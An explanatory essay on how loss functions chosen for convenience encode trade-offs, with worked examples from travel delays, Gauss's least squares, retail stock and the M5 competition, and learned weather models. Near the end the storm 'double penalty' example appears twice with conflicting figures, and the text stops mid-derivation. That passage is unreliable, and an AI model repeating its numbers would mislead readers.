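# Loss functions chosen for mathematical convenience and the values they encode

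## How a loss function expresses a preference

A loss function assigns a number to how bad an outcome or error is. Statisticians fit models to data by searching for the settings that make the average loss small, and most machine-learning systems learn the same way. Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots and insulin pumps, usually call it a "cost function". The designer has to supply the function before the search can start, because without it a computer has no way to rank one answer above another.

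A few rules do most of this work. Squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome, is the usual choice for predicting quantities, and cross-entropy, which charges a model for giving low probability to what happened, is the usual choice for predicting categories. Many controllers minimise a quadratic cost, a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared control effort. Systems that learn from rewards over time usually multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor, a number just below 1, for each step of delay. These rules became standard largely because they made problems solvable. The derivative of a square is a straight line, for instance, so the best-fitting line through a cloud of points drops out of a few linear equations that a person can solve by hand. (Carl Friedrich Gauss, who built much of the theory on the square, admitted that the choice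 was arbitrary.)

A loss function assigns a number to every error, so it also sets how much of one kind of error is worth accepting to avoid another. This trade-off expresses a preference, even if nobody meant to state one. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) defines a loss function as an encoding of how much the user cares about various mistakes, and adds that the common losses are "convenient general choices, but not necessarily the right choice for a particular application".

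### One journey, several right answers

Suppose a journey runs 10 minutes late with probability 0.6, 20 minutes late with probability 0.3 and 100 minutes late with probability 0.1. A traveller wants a single number, x, for how many minutes of delay to allow. A loss function L(x, y) assigns a penalty to each combination of x and the actual delay, y. The expected loss of x is the average penalty over the possible delays, weighted by their probabilities. The best prediction under that loss function is the x with the smallest expected loss.

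(In practice nobody hands a learning system the true probabilities. It has a stock of past examples, and it minimises the average loss over those. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, calls this recipe, empirical risk minimisation, the foundational principle of modern statistical machine learning.)

The table below shows the expected loss for four allowances under three rules. Absolute error is the size of the difference between x and y. The last column is for a traveller who considers a minute of lateness nineteen times as bad as a minute of waiting.

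| Minutes allowed | Squared error | Absolute error | Lateness at 19 times waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 840 | 12 | 228 |
| 20 | 700 | 14 | 158 |
| 22 | 696 | 15.6 | 156 |
| 100 | 6,780 | 78 | 78 |

The facts about the journey are the same in every column, but the best answer changes with the loss function. Under squared error it is 22 minutes, a delay that never occurs. Under absolute error it is 10 minutes, and for the traveller who hates being late it is 100.

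Squared error always leads to the mean, and the proof takes two lines. Let m be the mean of the random delay Y, and split the error Y − x into (Y − m) + (m − x). Squaring and averaging gives

E[(Y − x)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + (m − x)²,

because the cross term contains the average of Y − m, which is zero. The choice of x affects only the last term, and that term vanishes at x = m. Here m = 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 22.

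Under absolute error, raising x by a minute adds a minute of error if the delay is at or below x and removes a minute if the delay is above it. Raising x therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above x. This stops being true at the median, the point with half of the probability on either side. In the example, 60% of the probability is at 10 minutes, so the best x is 10 minutes, and it would still be 10 if the 100-minute delay were 1,000 minutes.

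The loss function can instead weight the two directions differently, counting 1 for each minute of waiting and k for each minute of lateness. Between 20 and 100 minutes, each extra minute allowed adds 0.9 on average to the loss from waiting and takes 0.1k off the loss from lateness, so it reduces the total if k is above 9. Between 10 and 20 minutes, it adds 0.6 and takes off 0.4k, so it reduces the total if k is above 1.5. A traveller should therefore allow 10 minutes if her k is below 1.5, 20 if it is between 1.5 and 9, and 100 if it is above 9, as when k is 19.

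The general form of this rule is the quantile loss. For a level α between 0 and 1,

L(x, y) = (1 − α)(x − y) if y is below x, and L(x, y) = α(y − x) otherwise.

The average quantile loss is smallest when the prediction is the α-quantile, the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability α. The penalty per unit for predicting too low is α/(1 − α) times the penalty for predicting too high, so a ratio of nineteen to one means α = 0.95. Setting α to one half makes the two penalties equal and gives the median.

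Road agencies have faced this choice. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Travel Time Reliability* recommends measures such as the 95th percentile of travel time. If a trip averages 20 minutes and needs a 40% buffer, the traveller should allow 28. If costs rise in proportion to minutes, anyone who plans for the 95th percentile is treating one minute late as being as bad as nineteen minutes early. The agency objects to the standard deviation, which is built on squared error, partly because it gives early and late arrivals equal weight while "the public cares much more about late arrivals". The choice of measure also changed how bad one policy looked. When Minnesota switched off the signals that meter traffic onto the freeways around Minneapolis in 2000, average travel times worsened by 22% and travel-time reliability by 91%.

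### The statistician, the optimist and the pessimist

Different losses have different best answers, so a forecaster needs to know the loss to know which answer to give. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, formalizes this as consistency. A loss is consistent for the mean if a forecaster who reports the mean of her beliefs always gets the lowest expected loss under those beliefs. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and the quantile loss for its quantile. Gneiting argues that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and then grade it with whichever error measure is at hand.

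Gneiting demonstrates this with a simulation. An asset's value each day is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance drifts daily around a long-run average of 1. The statistician knows the process and each day's variance, and she forecasts the true mean. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each of them with four common measures. Absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

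| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Lower values are better. Excluding the last row for now, the statistician, who knows everything there is to know, does best only under squared error. The pessimist beats her narrowly under absolute error and by a factor of eighteen under percentage error, and the optimist beats her under relative error.

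Mr. Bayes is the same statistician, now told which loss function will be used. He has no new information about the asset, but for each error measure he reports the forecast that minimises the expected error. Under absolute error, that is the median, which for this lopsided distribution is only 0.455 times the mean. Under relative error, it is 2.366 times the mean, because this measure divides the error by the forecast and so favours larger forecasts. Under percentage error, a forecast that is too low can never be off by more than 100%, while one that is too high is off by an enormous percentage on days when the asset is worth almost nothing. His best forecast is therefore practically zero (Gneiting used 0.0000000001).

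The example was chosen to make the difference between squared and absolute error large. With a symmetric distribution, the mean and the median coincide and the difference largely disappears. But delays, sales and asset values tend to be lopsided, and the measures in the table are commonly used. In three surveys of business forecasters that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error. By contrast, 58 of the 63 academic papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecasts by an average score used squared error.

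### Losses on stated probabilities

A forecaster can state probabilities instead of a single number. The loss then has to measure how well those probabilities matched what happened. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, averaged over cases.

Take the 100-minute delay, whose true probability is 0.1, and let a forecaster state the probability q. She pays −ln q if the delay happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, so her expected loss is

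−0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.1/q = 0.9/(1 − q), which holds at q = 0.1. She therefore minimizes her expected loss by reporting her honest estimate, and the same algebra works for any true probability. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking losses lack it. If her loss were the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 for a delay, 0 for none), her expected loss would be 0.1 + 0.8q, and she would minimize it by reporting that a delay has no chance of happening.

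Proper scoring rules began in weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. The Brier score is squared error applied to the forecast probability. They also point out that minimising log loss is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular method of estimating probability distributions, so cross-entropy had a long history in statistics before machine learning adopted it.

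Any proper rule will do for a forecaster who knows the true probability, since they all reward reporting it, but the choice of rule matters for forecasters who don't. For example, a complacent forecaster might put the chance of the long delay at 0.01, and a nervous one might put it at 0.2.

| Stated probability (truth: 0.1) | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
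| 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.362 | 0.100 |

Log loss ranks the nervous forecaster above the complacent one, while the Brier score reverses the order. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because these scores are already long-run averages. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements between proper rules are unavoidable when forecasts are imperfect. Trained systems are practically always imperfect, so choosing between proper rules still means choosing which mistakes matter.

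*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a person takes a precaution whenever the stated probability exceeds some threshold θ, and loses θ if the precaution was needless and 1 − θ if a needed one was not taken. Every proper score for a two-outcome event is, up to technical conditions, a weighted sum of such people's losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights them by 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 0.01 as at one half. The complacent forecaster misleads people whose thresholds lie between 0.01 and 0.1, and the nervous one misleads those between 0.1 and 0.2. Log loss gives the first group far more weight, so it suits a world in which people act on small probabilities.

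The same analysis applies to quantities, and it gives a better reason to use squared error than convenience. Suppose that a buyer purchases an asset whenever its predicted value x exceeds its price. If the price falls between x and the true value y, she either overpays or misses a bargain, and she loses the difference between y and the price. Her total loss over every possible price, all equally weighted, is exactly half the squared error. Squared error is therefore a sensible summary for someone who will use a forecast in many decisions whose thresholds she cannot foresee. Another argument for it, which Gneiting takes from the statistician Leonard Savage, is that squared error is, up to a constant multiple, the only smooth loss that is consistent for the mean and depends only on the difference between prediction and outcome. Neither argument makes the mean the right quantity to predict,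 and it is the wrong one for the traveller with a flight to catch.

If one forecast does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well under every loss in the family, so the choice among those losses doesn't matter. Ehm and colleagues propose a plot, the Murphy diagram, for checking whether this holds. They add that forecasts in practice are rarely ideal, and that rankings then depend on the loss.

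### What it means to encode a value

A loss function encodes a value in the sense that it implies a rate for trading one kind of error against another. Anyone can read that rate from the formula without running the system or asking about the designer's intent. Whether a system trained on the loss comes to hold the preference as its own is a separate question. Only these trade-off ratios matter, because multiplying the loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best prediction.

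There are five places to look for the trade-off.

- Overshooting against undershooting. Squared and absolute error charge the same for a minute too many as for a minute too few. The quantile loss charges in the ratio α/(1 − α).
- One large error against many small ones. Under squared error a single miss of 100 minutes is as bad as a hundred misses of 10 minutes. Under absolute error it is as bad as ten.
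- One type of case against another. The zero-one loss, standard for judging classifiers, charges 1 for any wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that a missed fire costs the same as a false alarm.
- Now against later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward today.
- One person against another. An average over cases lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for one, and somebody's interests decide what counts as a loss at all. In Varshney's example of loan approval, the applicant wants a yes regardless of the risk, the lender wants a yes only where repayment is likely, and society wants protected groups to get fair treatment. The usual loss function matches the lender's view.

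The fire alarm shows how much a default loss can differ from anyone's real costs. In the textbook, the house is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000, so it pays to call as soon as the probability of fire exceeds 2,000/3,002,000, or about 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows that the zero-one loss corresponds to a threshold of one half, so an alarm that minimised it would stay silent until a fire was more likely than not.

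### Training loss, evaluation metric and decision cost

However, a designer can leave the brigade's bill out of the alarm's training, use a proper scoring rule to train the alarm to estimate the probability of a fire, and let each household apply its own threshold afterwards. This adjustment after training is the main reply to the complaint that standard losses encode the wrong values. Assessing that reply requires distinguishing between the training loss, which the system minimises while it learns, the evaluation metric, which people use to grade it, and the decision cost, which is the harm its errors do to the people affected.

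Uber's system for predicting arrival times was trained with one measure of error and graded with others. In *DeeprETA*, Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues (2022) explain that calculating a fare calls for a mean, while the times shown to customers may call for quantiles. As a compromise, they used a training loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that extreme journeys do not dominate. It also has an adjustable weight for predictions that are too low against those that are too high, because being late is worse than being early. They then graded the system on the mean, median and 95th percentile of the absolute error, which all count a minute early and a minute late the same. These metrics differed on whether rides or deliveries improved more over the plain route planner. The median error fell by 6.25% for rides and 2.26% for deliveries, while the 95th percentile fell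 by 7.62% for rides and 11.05% for deliveries.

A more accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision. Suppose two routes take 15 and 20 minutes. A system that predicts 30 and 40 minutes is far off, but the driver still picks the faster route. A system that predicts 18 and 17 is off by only 3 minutes on each, but the driver picks the slower route, which takes 5 minutes longer. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) proves that when a decision's objective is linear in the predicted quantities, perfect predictions guarantee perfect decisions, but many imperfect predictions also lead to perfect decisions, including any that are wrong by a common positive factor.

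The *Metrics and scoring* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, advises designers to treat predicting and deciding as separate steps. Under this approach, they first choose which feature of the distribution the application needs, then train and grade the model with one loss that is consistent for that feature. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives a reason for caution about combining the steps by weighting the training loss by human preferences. The weighting changes what training rewards a model for learning about each case, as well as what the model reports, and this change may work against the people whose preferences were used.

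Adjusting an output after training works only if the output contains the necessary information. Given a probability of fire, every household on the street can apply its own threshold for acting. A system trained on squared error would output only the number 22 for the traveller. She couldn't tell from it that a 100-minute delay was possible, and applying a threshold later wouldn't recover that information.

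### The shape of a loss and its target

Everything so far concerns the shape of a loss, meaning how it penalizes a gap between prediction and outcome. A designer also chooses the target, the quantity that y stands for, and can choose the wrong one even when the shape is right. If the traveller has a connection to catch, she needs to know the delay on arrival, and even a perfect 95% quantile of the departure delay is of little use to her. The best-known case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that a widely used program for identifying patients who needed extra help predicted their health spending instead of their illness. It also found that less money is spent on the care of Black patients, and that correcting the resulting disparity would raise their share of those helped from 17.7% to 46.5%.

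## Squared or absolute error, from Gauss to retail forecasting

Scientists used absolute error before they used squared error. In the 1750s, Roger Boscovich wanted to know whether the Earth bulges at the equator. He had measurements of the length of one degree of latitude at five different latitudes. If the Earth bulges, these lengths should rise in a nearly straight line with the squared sine of the latitude, so he needed to fit a line to five points that didn't quite line up. Portnoy (2018), in *The shock of the mean*, recounts that Boscovich first computed a slope from each of the ten pairs of measurements and averaged the middle eight. Five years later he found a better method. Among the lines whose errors sum to zero, he chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute errors. Portnoy considers this the first time anyone looked for the best procedure under a specified loss function.

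A generation later, Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the median minimises the sum of absolute errors. He suggested the same criterion for problems with several unknowns, such as finding the orbit of a comet, but had no way to solve them.

Adrien-Marie Legendre published a method that could in 1805, and Gauss gave it a basis in probability in 1809. Both minimised the sum of squared errors. To fit a line a + bx to observations y, one sets the derivatives of that sum with respect to a and b to zero, which gives

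Σ(y − a − bx) = 0 and Σx(y − a − bx) = 0.

The first equation is Boscovich's condition that the errors sum to zero. Both equations are linear in a and b. A problem with six unknowns gives six linear equations, which a patient person can solve by elimination.

Absolute error gives no such equations. Its derivative is +1 or −1 depending on which side of the line an observation lies, however far away it is. Plotted against a and b, the sum of absolute errors is a surface made of flat facets. Its lowest point is at a corner, where the line passes exactly through two of the observations. Gauss knew this, and apparently objected that the other observations affect the fit only through the signs of their errors. But as Portnoy points out, because the best fit passes exactly through some of the observations, Gauss could have solved many of his smaller problems by trying every such fit. Boscovich's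 five measurements would have required trying ten lines, one for each pair.

In 1823, Gauss returned to the choice between squared and absolute error. He asked whether making an error twice as large is as bad as making the smaller error twice, or worse. He wrote that no mathematical proof could settle this, and that Laplace's convention of using absolute error was "no less arbitrary than mine". He kept squared error because absolute error is hard to treat analytically, while the results of squaring have a "wonderful simplicity and generality".

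Portnoy concludes that the mean became dominant mainly because of convenience and subjective preference. He finds absolute error more natural because it is in the same units as the measurements. The mean is also no longer much more convenient, since linear programming, a standard computer method, now minimises absolute error easily and is sometimes faster than least squares.

### Better arguments for squaring

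A forecaster with a modern computer therefore needs a better reason to square errors than the one Gauss gave in 1823. Several better reasons exist, and Gauss supplied two of them.

Gauss's 1809 argument concerns measurement errors that follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The probability density of an error u is then proportional to exp(−u²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. The densities of independent errors multiply, so the logarithm of their joint density is a constant minus Σu²/2σ². The line that makes the data most probable is therefore the line with the smallest sum of squares. Magnus (2022), in *Gauss on least-squares and maximum-likelihood estimation*, credits Gauss with the first proof of this result. Gauss also wanted to show the converse, that the mean is the most likely value only if errors are normal. Magnus argues that his reasoning, which later commentators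 called circular, was correct but covered only data that take two distinct values.

This argument replaces a choice of loss function with a claim about the errors that we can test against data. Laplace had already found the error distribution that favours the median, with a density proportional to exp(−|u|/b). If errors are normal, the median needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision in large samples. If they follow Laplace's distribution, the mean needs twice as many as the median. With heavier tails, averaging may not improve precision at all. Under the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but occasionally produces enormous errors, the average of a thousand observations is exactly as scattered as a single one.

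A single unusual observation can change which of two forecasters has the lower squared error. In an example from *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecaster always predicts 11, and another predicts half a unit too low every month. The second has the lower mean squared error, 0.25 against 1. If one month's sales of 10 become 20 and the forecasts stay the same, the second forecaster's mean squared error rises to 11.25 and the first's to 9. The second still has the lower mean absolute error, 1.5 against 1.8. Whether that month should have so much influence depends on whether the 20 was a typing mistake or a rush that emptied the shelves.

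Gauss's second argument, also from 1823, does not need the bell curve. Suppose the errors average zero, are uncorrelated and have the same finite variance σ². Consider every estimate that is a weighted sum of the observations and is correct on average. For a single unknown quantity and n observations, the weights w must sum to 1, and the variance of the estimate is

σ²Σw² = σ²/n + σ²Σ(w − 1/n)².

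This is smallest when every weight is 1/n, which gives the mean. The Gauss–Markov theorem generalizes this result to any number of unknowns, and gives least squares. According to Magnus, Gauss told the astronomer Friedrich Bessel in 1839 that he thought this approach more fundamental than his first, for a reason he had never made public.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, though. Variance is itself an average squared error, so the theorem is a reason to use least squares for someone who already judges estimates by squared error. It also covers only fixed weighted sums of the observations, which excludes the median. The median can therefore have a lower variance than the mean without contradicting the theorem, and under Laplace's error distribution it has about half the mean's variance in large samples.

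Another argument for squared error comes from addition. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and if the quantities are independent, the variance of the sum is also the sum of their variances. Medians don't generally add in this way. Suppose a shop sells none of an item on 60% of days and 5 units on the other 40%, with each day independent of the rest. The mean is 2 units for one day and 4 for two days. The median is 0 for one day but 5 for two days, because the chance of at least one sale in two days is 64%. These rules matter a good deal to a retailer who adds up forecasts across days, products and stores, although the blog post *Why squared error* classes them as merely convenient. The rule for variances fails when sales move together, as they do when a heatwave raises demand for every cold drink at once. Even a correct variance doesn't measure what a missed sale costs.

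The most general defence applies to any smooth loss function L(e) with its minimum at an error of zero. By Taylor's theorem,

L(e) ≈ L(0) + L′(0)e + ½L″(0)e².

The slope L′(0) is zero at a minimum, and the constant L(0) doesn't affect the choice, so for small errors only the quadratic term matters (provided L″(0) isn't zero). For example, the loss exp(e) − e − 1 penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. At errors of +0.1 and −0.1 it is 0.0052 and 0.0048, and the quadratic approximation gives 0.005 for both. At errors of +3 and −3 it is 16.1 and 2.0, while the approximation gives 4.5 for both. So a user can ignore the asymmetry only if their forecasts are very accurate. The argument also requires the loss to be smooth at zero. If each missed sale costs 3 and each unsold unit costs 1, the loss has a corner there and stays lopsided however small the errors become.

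### How people price their own errors

In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested whether people's loss function is quadratic when they point at a target. They shifted a cursor away from the hand by a random amount drawn from a lopsided distribution. A person should compensate for the most common shift to get as many direct hits as possible, for the median shift to minimise absolute error, and for the mean shift to minimise squared error. How much people compensate therefore reveals their loss function.

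Körding and Wolpert found that loss grew more slowly than the square of the error for large errors. One curve that fitted well was the error raised to the power 1.67, under which an error ten times as large produces about 47 times the loss, instead of 100 times. Another was nearly quadratic close to the target and levelled off further out.

Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, repeated the method on a much noisier task. Their 24 participants followed a moving line with a cursor controlled by electrical signals from their forearm muscles. The best-fitting power was 1.69, almost the same as before, even though typical errors were at least thirty times as large. The levelling curve fitted the new data only when its width was increased from 2 centimetres to 17. This suggests that people scale their penalty for errors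 to the task and do not simply stop caring beyond some fixed distance.

Other experiments have found loss functions closer to squared error. In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017) asked 30 people to make 2,000 reaches each. When participants had the least visual information, their average aim was within about a millimetre of the point that minimised squared error. The same was true of a group given money and a pleasant sound for hitting the target, although a different aim would have earned them more hits. In a second experiment, people who learned only whether they had hit or missed aimed for the most hits. Feedback also mattered in *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, where participants timed an interval. After the experimenters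 switched from a skewed error display to a standard one, a standard squared loss was the best explanation of behaviour for four of six participants, and the skewed loss for none.

These results make squared error a fair approximation for hand movements, though they don't show that humans have one fixed loss function. Sensinger and colleagues suggest that engineers can first optimise a system with a quadratic loss, because the mathematics is dependable, and then run the optimisation again from that solution with the error raised to the power of 1.68.

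### How much to stock

A shop's costs are easier to state than a person's. For the item that sells 0 units on 60% of days and 5 on the rest, suppose the shop loses 3 for each missed sale and 1 for each unit left unsold at closing. It has to choose its stock, s, before it knows the day's demand, D.

The traveller's reasoning about extra minutes also applies to extra units of stock. One more unit saves 3 if demand exceeds s and costs 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth having as long as P(D ≤ s) is below 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. P(D ≤ s) is 0.6 for any stock from 0 to 4 units and 1 at 5 units, so the shop should stock 5. In general, with a cost of u per missed sale and v per unsold unit, the best stock is the smallest s for which P(D ≤ s) is at least u/(u + v). Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will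 come. The best stock is a quantile of demand, and the shop's cost is the quantile loss with α = 0.75, multiplied by 4.

The table gives the average daily loss for three quantities. The last two columns show the shop's costs when a missed sale costs 3 and when it costs 10. An unsold unit costs 1 in both.

| Forecast or stock | Absolute error | Squared error | Missed sale costs 3 | Missed sale costs 10 |
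|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 6 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

A forecaster who minimises absolute error predicts 0, and a shop that stocked this forecast would never sell anything. A forecaster who minimises squared error predicts 2. That is also a poor stock level, because it leaves 2 units unsold on most days and falls 3 short on the others. But it is better than 0 whenever a missed sale costs more than 1.5 times as much as an unsold unit. Among stock levels of 0, 2 and 5, the squared-error forecast is never the best for this item (except in a tie) and never the worst, so it is a tolerable hedge for someone who doesn't know the costs. Someone who does know them can do better with the quantile.

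The choice between squared and absolute error matters less if the item doesn't spoil and the shop orders once a month. Over 30 days, the mean and median number of days with sales are both 12, so minimising either error gives a forecast of 60 units. With the 3-to-1 costs, the best stock for the month is 70 units. However, adding up 30 daily forecasts that each minimise absolute error would still give 0.

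### Percentage error

About half of the business forecasters in the surveys described earlier used absolute percentage error, and between 6% and 10% used squared error. In an older survey from 1982, which Gneiting also cites, the shares were 9% and 27%. The surveys reached different people, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Gneiting guesses that percentages are popular because businesses mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which cannot be negative. A manager can also use percentages to compare forecast errors for a product that sells thousands of units with those for one that sells ten.

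Percentage error favours low forecasts because it divides by the outcome, which is why the pessimist did so well under it. The best forecast under this measure is the median after weighting the probability of each possible outcome y by 1/y.

*Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Forecasting 3.5 every time gives an average percentage error of 71%. The error rises to 81% for a forecast of 4, but falls to 61% for a forecast of 3 and 52% for a forecast of 2. The extra weights on the outcomes 1 to 6 are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, and half of the total weight is reached at 2. The textbook warns that a forecaster who understood this might be tempted to cut every forecast from the company's software by, say, 10%. For a shop that loses three times as much on a missed sale as on an unsold unit, this bias is in the wrong direction.

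Days without sales are a further problem because calculating the percentage means dividing by zero. Some forecasting software simply leaves those days out. For the item above, only the days with 5 sales would remain, and the best forecast would be 5. A "symmetric" version of the measure divides by the average of forecast and outcome instead. On a day without sales, the error is then 200% for any positive forecast, whether it was 1 unit or 1,000. If the software counts a forecast of 0 on such a day as correct, the best forecast for the item is 0. Two companies that both say they minimise percentage error could therefore make different forecasts for the same item, one of 5 and the other of 0.

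Combining the percentage errors differently can make the measure worse. Coleman (2025), in *Total Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, examines a version that multiplies the percentage errors together and takes a root instead of averaging them. A single perfect forecast then makes the total zero, however bad the others are.

### Why the M5 competition used squares

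The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the 1980s, ask teams to forecast thousands of real series and rank the teams by a common measure. Earlier rounds relied partly on percentage errors. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) objected that the measures used in two of these rounds could be infinite or undefined in common situations. They proposed dividing a method's absolute errors by the average absolute error, on past data, of a naive forecast that repeats the previous value. The fourth competition used a variant of this scaled error alongside the symmetric percentage error.

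The fifth, M5, ran in 2020 on Walmart sales data for 3,049 products in ten stores. Teams had to forecast daily sales 28 days ahead. According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, most of the series were intermittent, with sporadic sales and many zeros. This made absolute error a poor choice. *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* (2022) cites earlier work by the forecaster Stephan Kolassa showing that a flat forecast of zero is often "best" by absolute error for such products. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent purchases, zero is the best forecast for every product that sells fewer than about 0.69 units a day on average. Scaling doesn't help, because dividing all the errors for a product by the same number doesn't change its best forecast.

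In *The M5 Accuracy competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) therefore kept the scaling but switched to squared errors. Their measure divides the average squared error over the 28 days by the average squared day-to-day change in the past data, then takes the square root. For the item above, a forecast of 0 scores about 0.91 and a forecast of 2 about 0.71, where lower is better. With absolute errors instead, the forecast of 0 would score 0.83 and the forecast of 2 would score 1.00. The organisers said they wanted accurate forecasts of average sales, and that absolute error would have favoured methods that forecast close to zero.

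Another reason is the way the organisers combined the forecasts. Teams submitted 30,490 forecasts, one for each product in each store that sold it, and the organisers added them up to get forecasts for departments, stores, states and the whole company. If a store carried 1,000 items like the one above, the squared-error forecasts would add up to the correct average of 2,000 units a day, while the absolute-error ones would add up to zero. Squared error would therefore be much more useful for planning that store's deliveries or staffing, though Gauss did not have this use in mind when he chose it.

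The M5 organizers also had to decide how much each series should count. Coleman notes that the usual totals treat every unit alike, which he calls impartiality. Makridakis and colleagues instead weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars, because they wanted to find methods valuable to retailers. The same scaled error therefore counts more on an expensive, popular product than on a cheap one that few people buy, though those few may depend on it. The organizers gave equal weight to all twelve levels of aggregation, from single products to the whole company, because the competition did not focus on "a particular decision-making problem".

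In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) measured how much the ranking of methods changes between similar datasets. They found that rankings were less stable under the M5 setup than under other measures. Even when a measure targets the right quantity, noise can affect which method wins.

Of the 5,507 teams, 415 beat the organisers' best simple benchmark, and the five winners reduced its error by more than 20%. These are improvements in forecasting average sales. M5's scoring did not include the cost of a missed sale or an unsold unit, so its results do not show how much money the winning methods would save a shop. *Error measures* cites research on stock control in which better scores on standard measures did not lead directly to better decisions, and recommends simulating the decisions themselves.

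Recent work has continued to improve the forecasts. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) reports results in line with M5, where combinations of decision trees outperformed neural networks. It also cites evidence from the fashion retailer Zalando that the errors of one type of neural network fall predictably as the training data grow. Better models and more data bring a forecast closer to the number that minimises the loss, but under squared error that number is still the mean. The shop with the 3-to-1 costs would therefore stock too little even if it followed a perfect forecast of the mean.

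The organisers did provide for such a shop by putting half of the $100,000 in prize money into a parallel contest on uncertainty. Teams forecast nine quantiles for each series (the median and the ends of four prediction intervals), and the organisers scored them with a scaled quantile loss. One of the nine was the 75% quantile, which is the amount for this shop to stock.

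## Weather models trained on squared error

A conventional weather model solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a global grid. A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, which typically takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. Feeding each output back in as the next input extends the forecast to ten days or more. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, predicts six variables at 13 heights and five more at the surface, or about 86 million numbers per step. Its developers trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979, using a weighted sum of the squared errors in all of those numbers.

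Forecasting centres already use such models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its own, AIFS Single, into operation on 25 February 2025, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) confirms that it was trained on squared error. The first learned models matched or beat ECMWF's physics-based model on standard scores, and they produce a forecast in minutes. But predicting the mean minimises squared error, so each of the 86 million numbers drifts towards its average across the possible outcomes, and the resulting map may not look like real weather.

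### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 20 metres per second in one square of the map, and is equally likely to strike any of five squares. A forecast that puts the full storm in the wrong square is 20 too low where the storm strikes and 20 too high where it was forecast, so its squared errors add up to 800. A forecast with no storm makes only the first error and scores 400. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

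Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of five equally likely map squares and leave the other four calm. A forecaster who puts the storm in one square has a one in five chance of being right, so her expected loss, the squared error summed over all five squares, is 640. The best forecast under squared error is 4 metres per second in every square. This forecast shows no storm, but it halves her loss to 320, because it is 16 too low in one square (256) and 4 too high in each of the other four (64 in total).

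For physics-based models the double penalty was mainly a nuisance in grading. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show what happens when it becomes part of the training loss. Let Y be the quantity to predict, measured from its average and scaled so that its variance is 1. Let X be a forecast with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with Y. Then

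E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = σ² + 1 − 2σρ.

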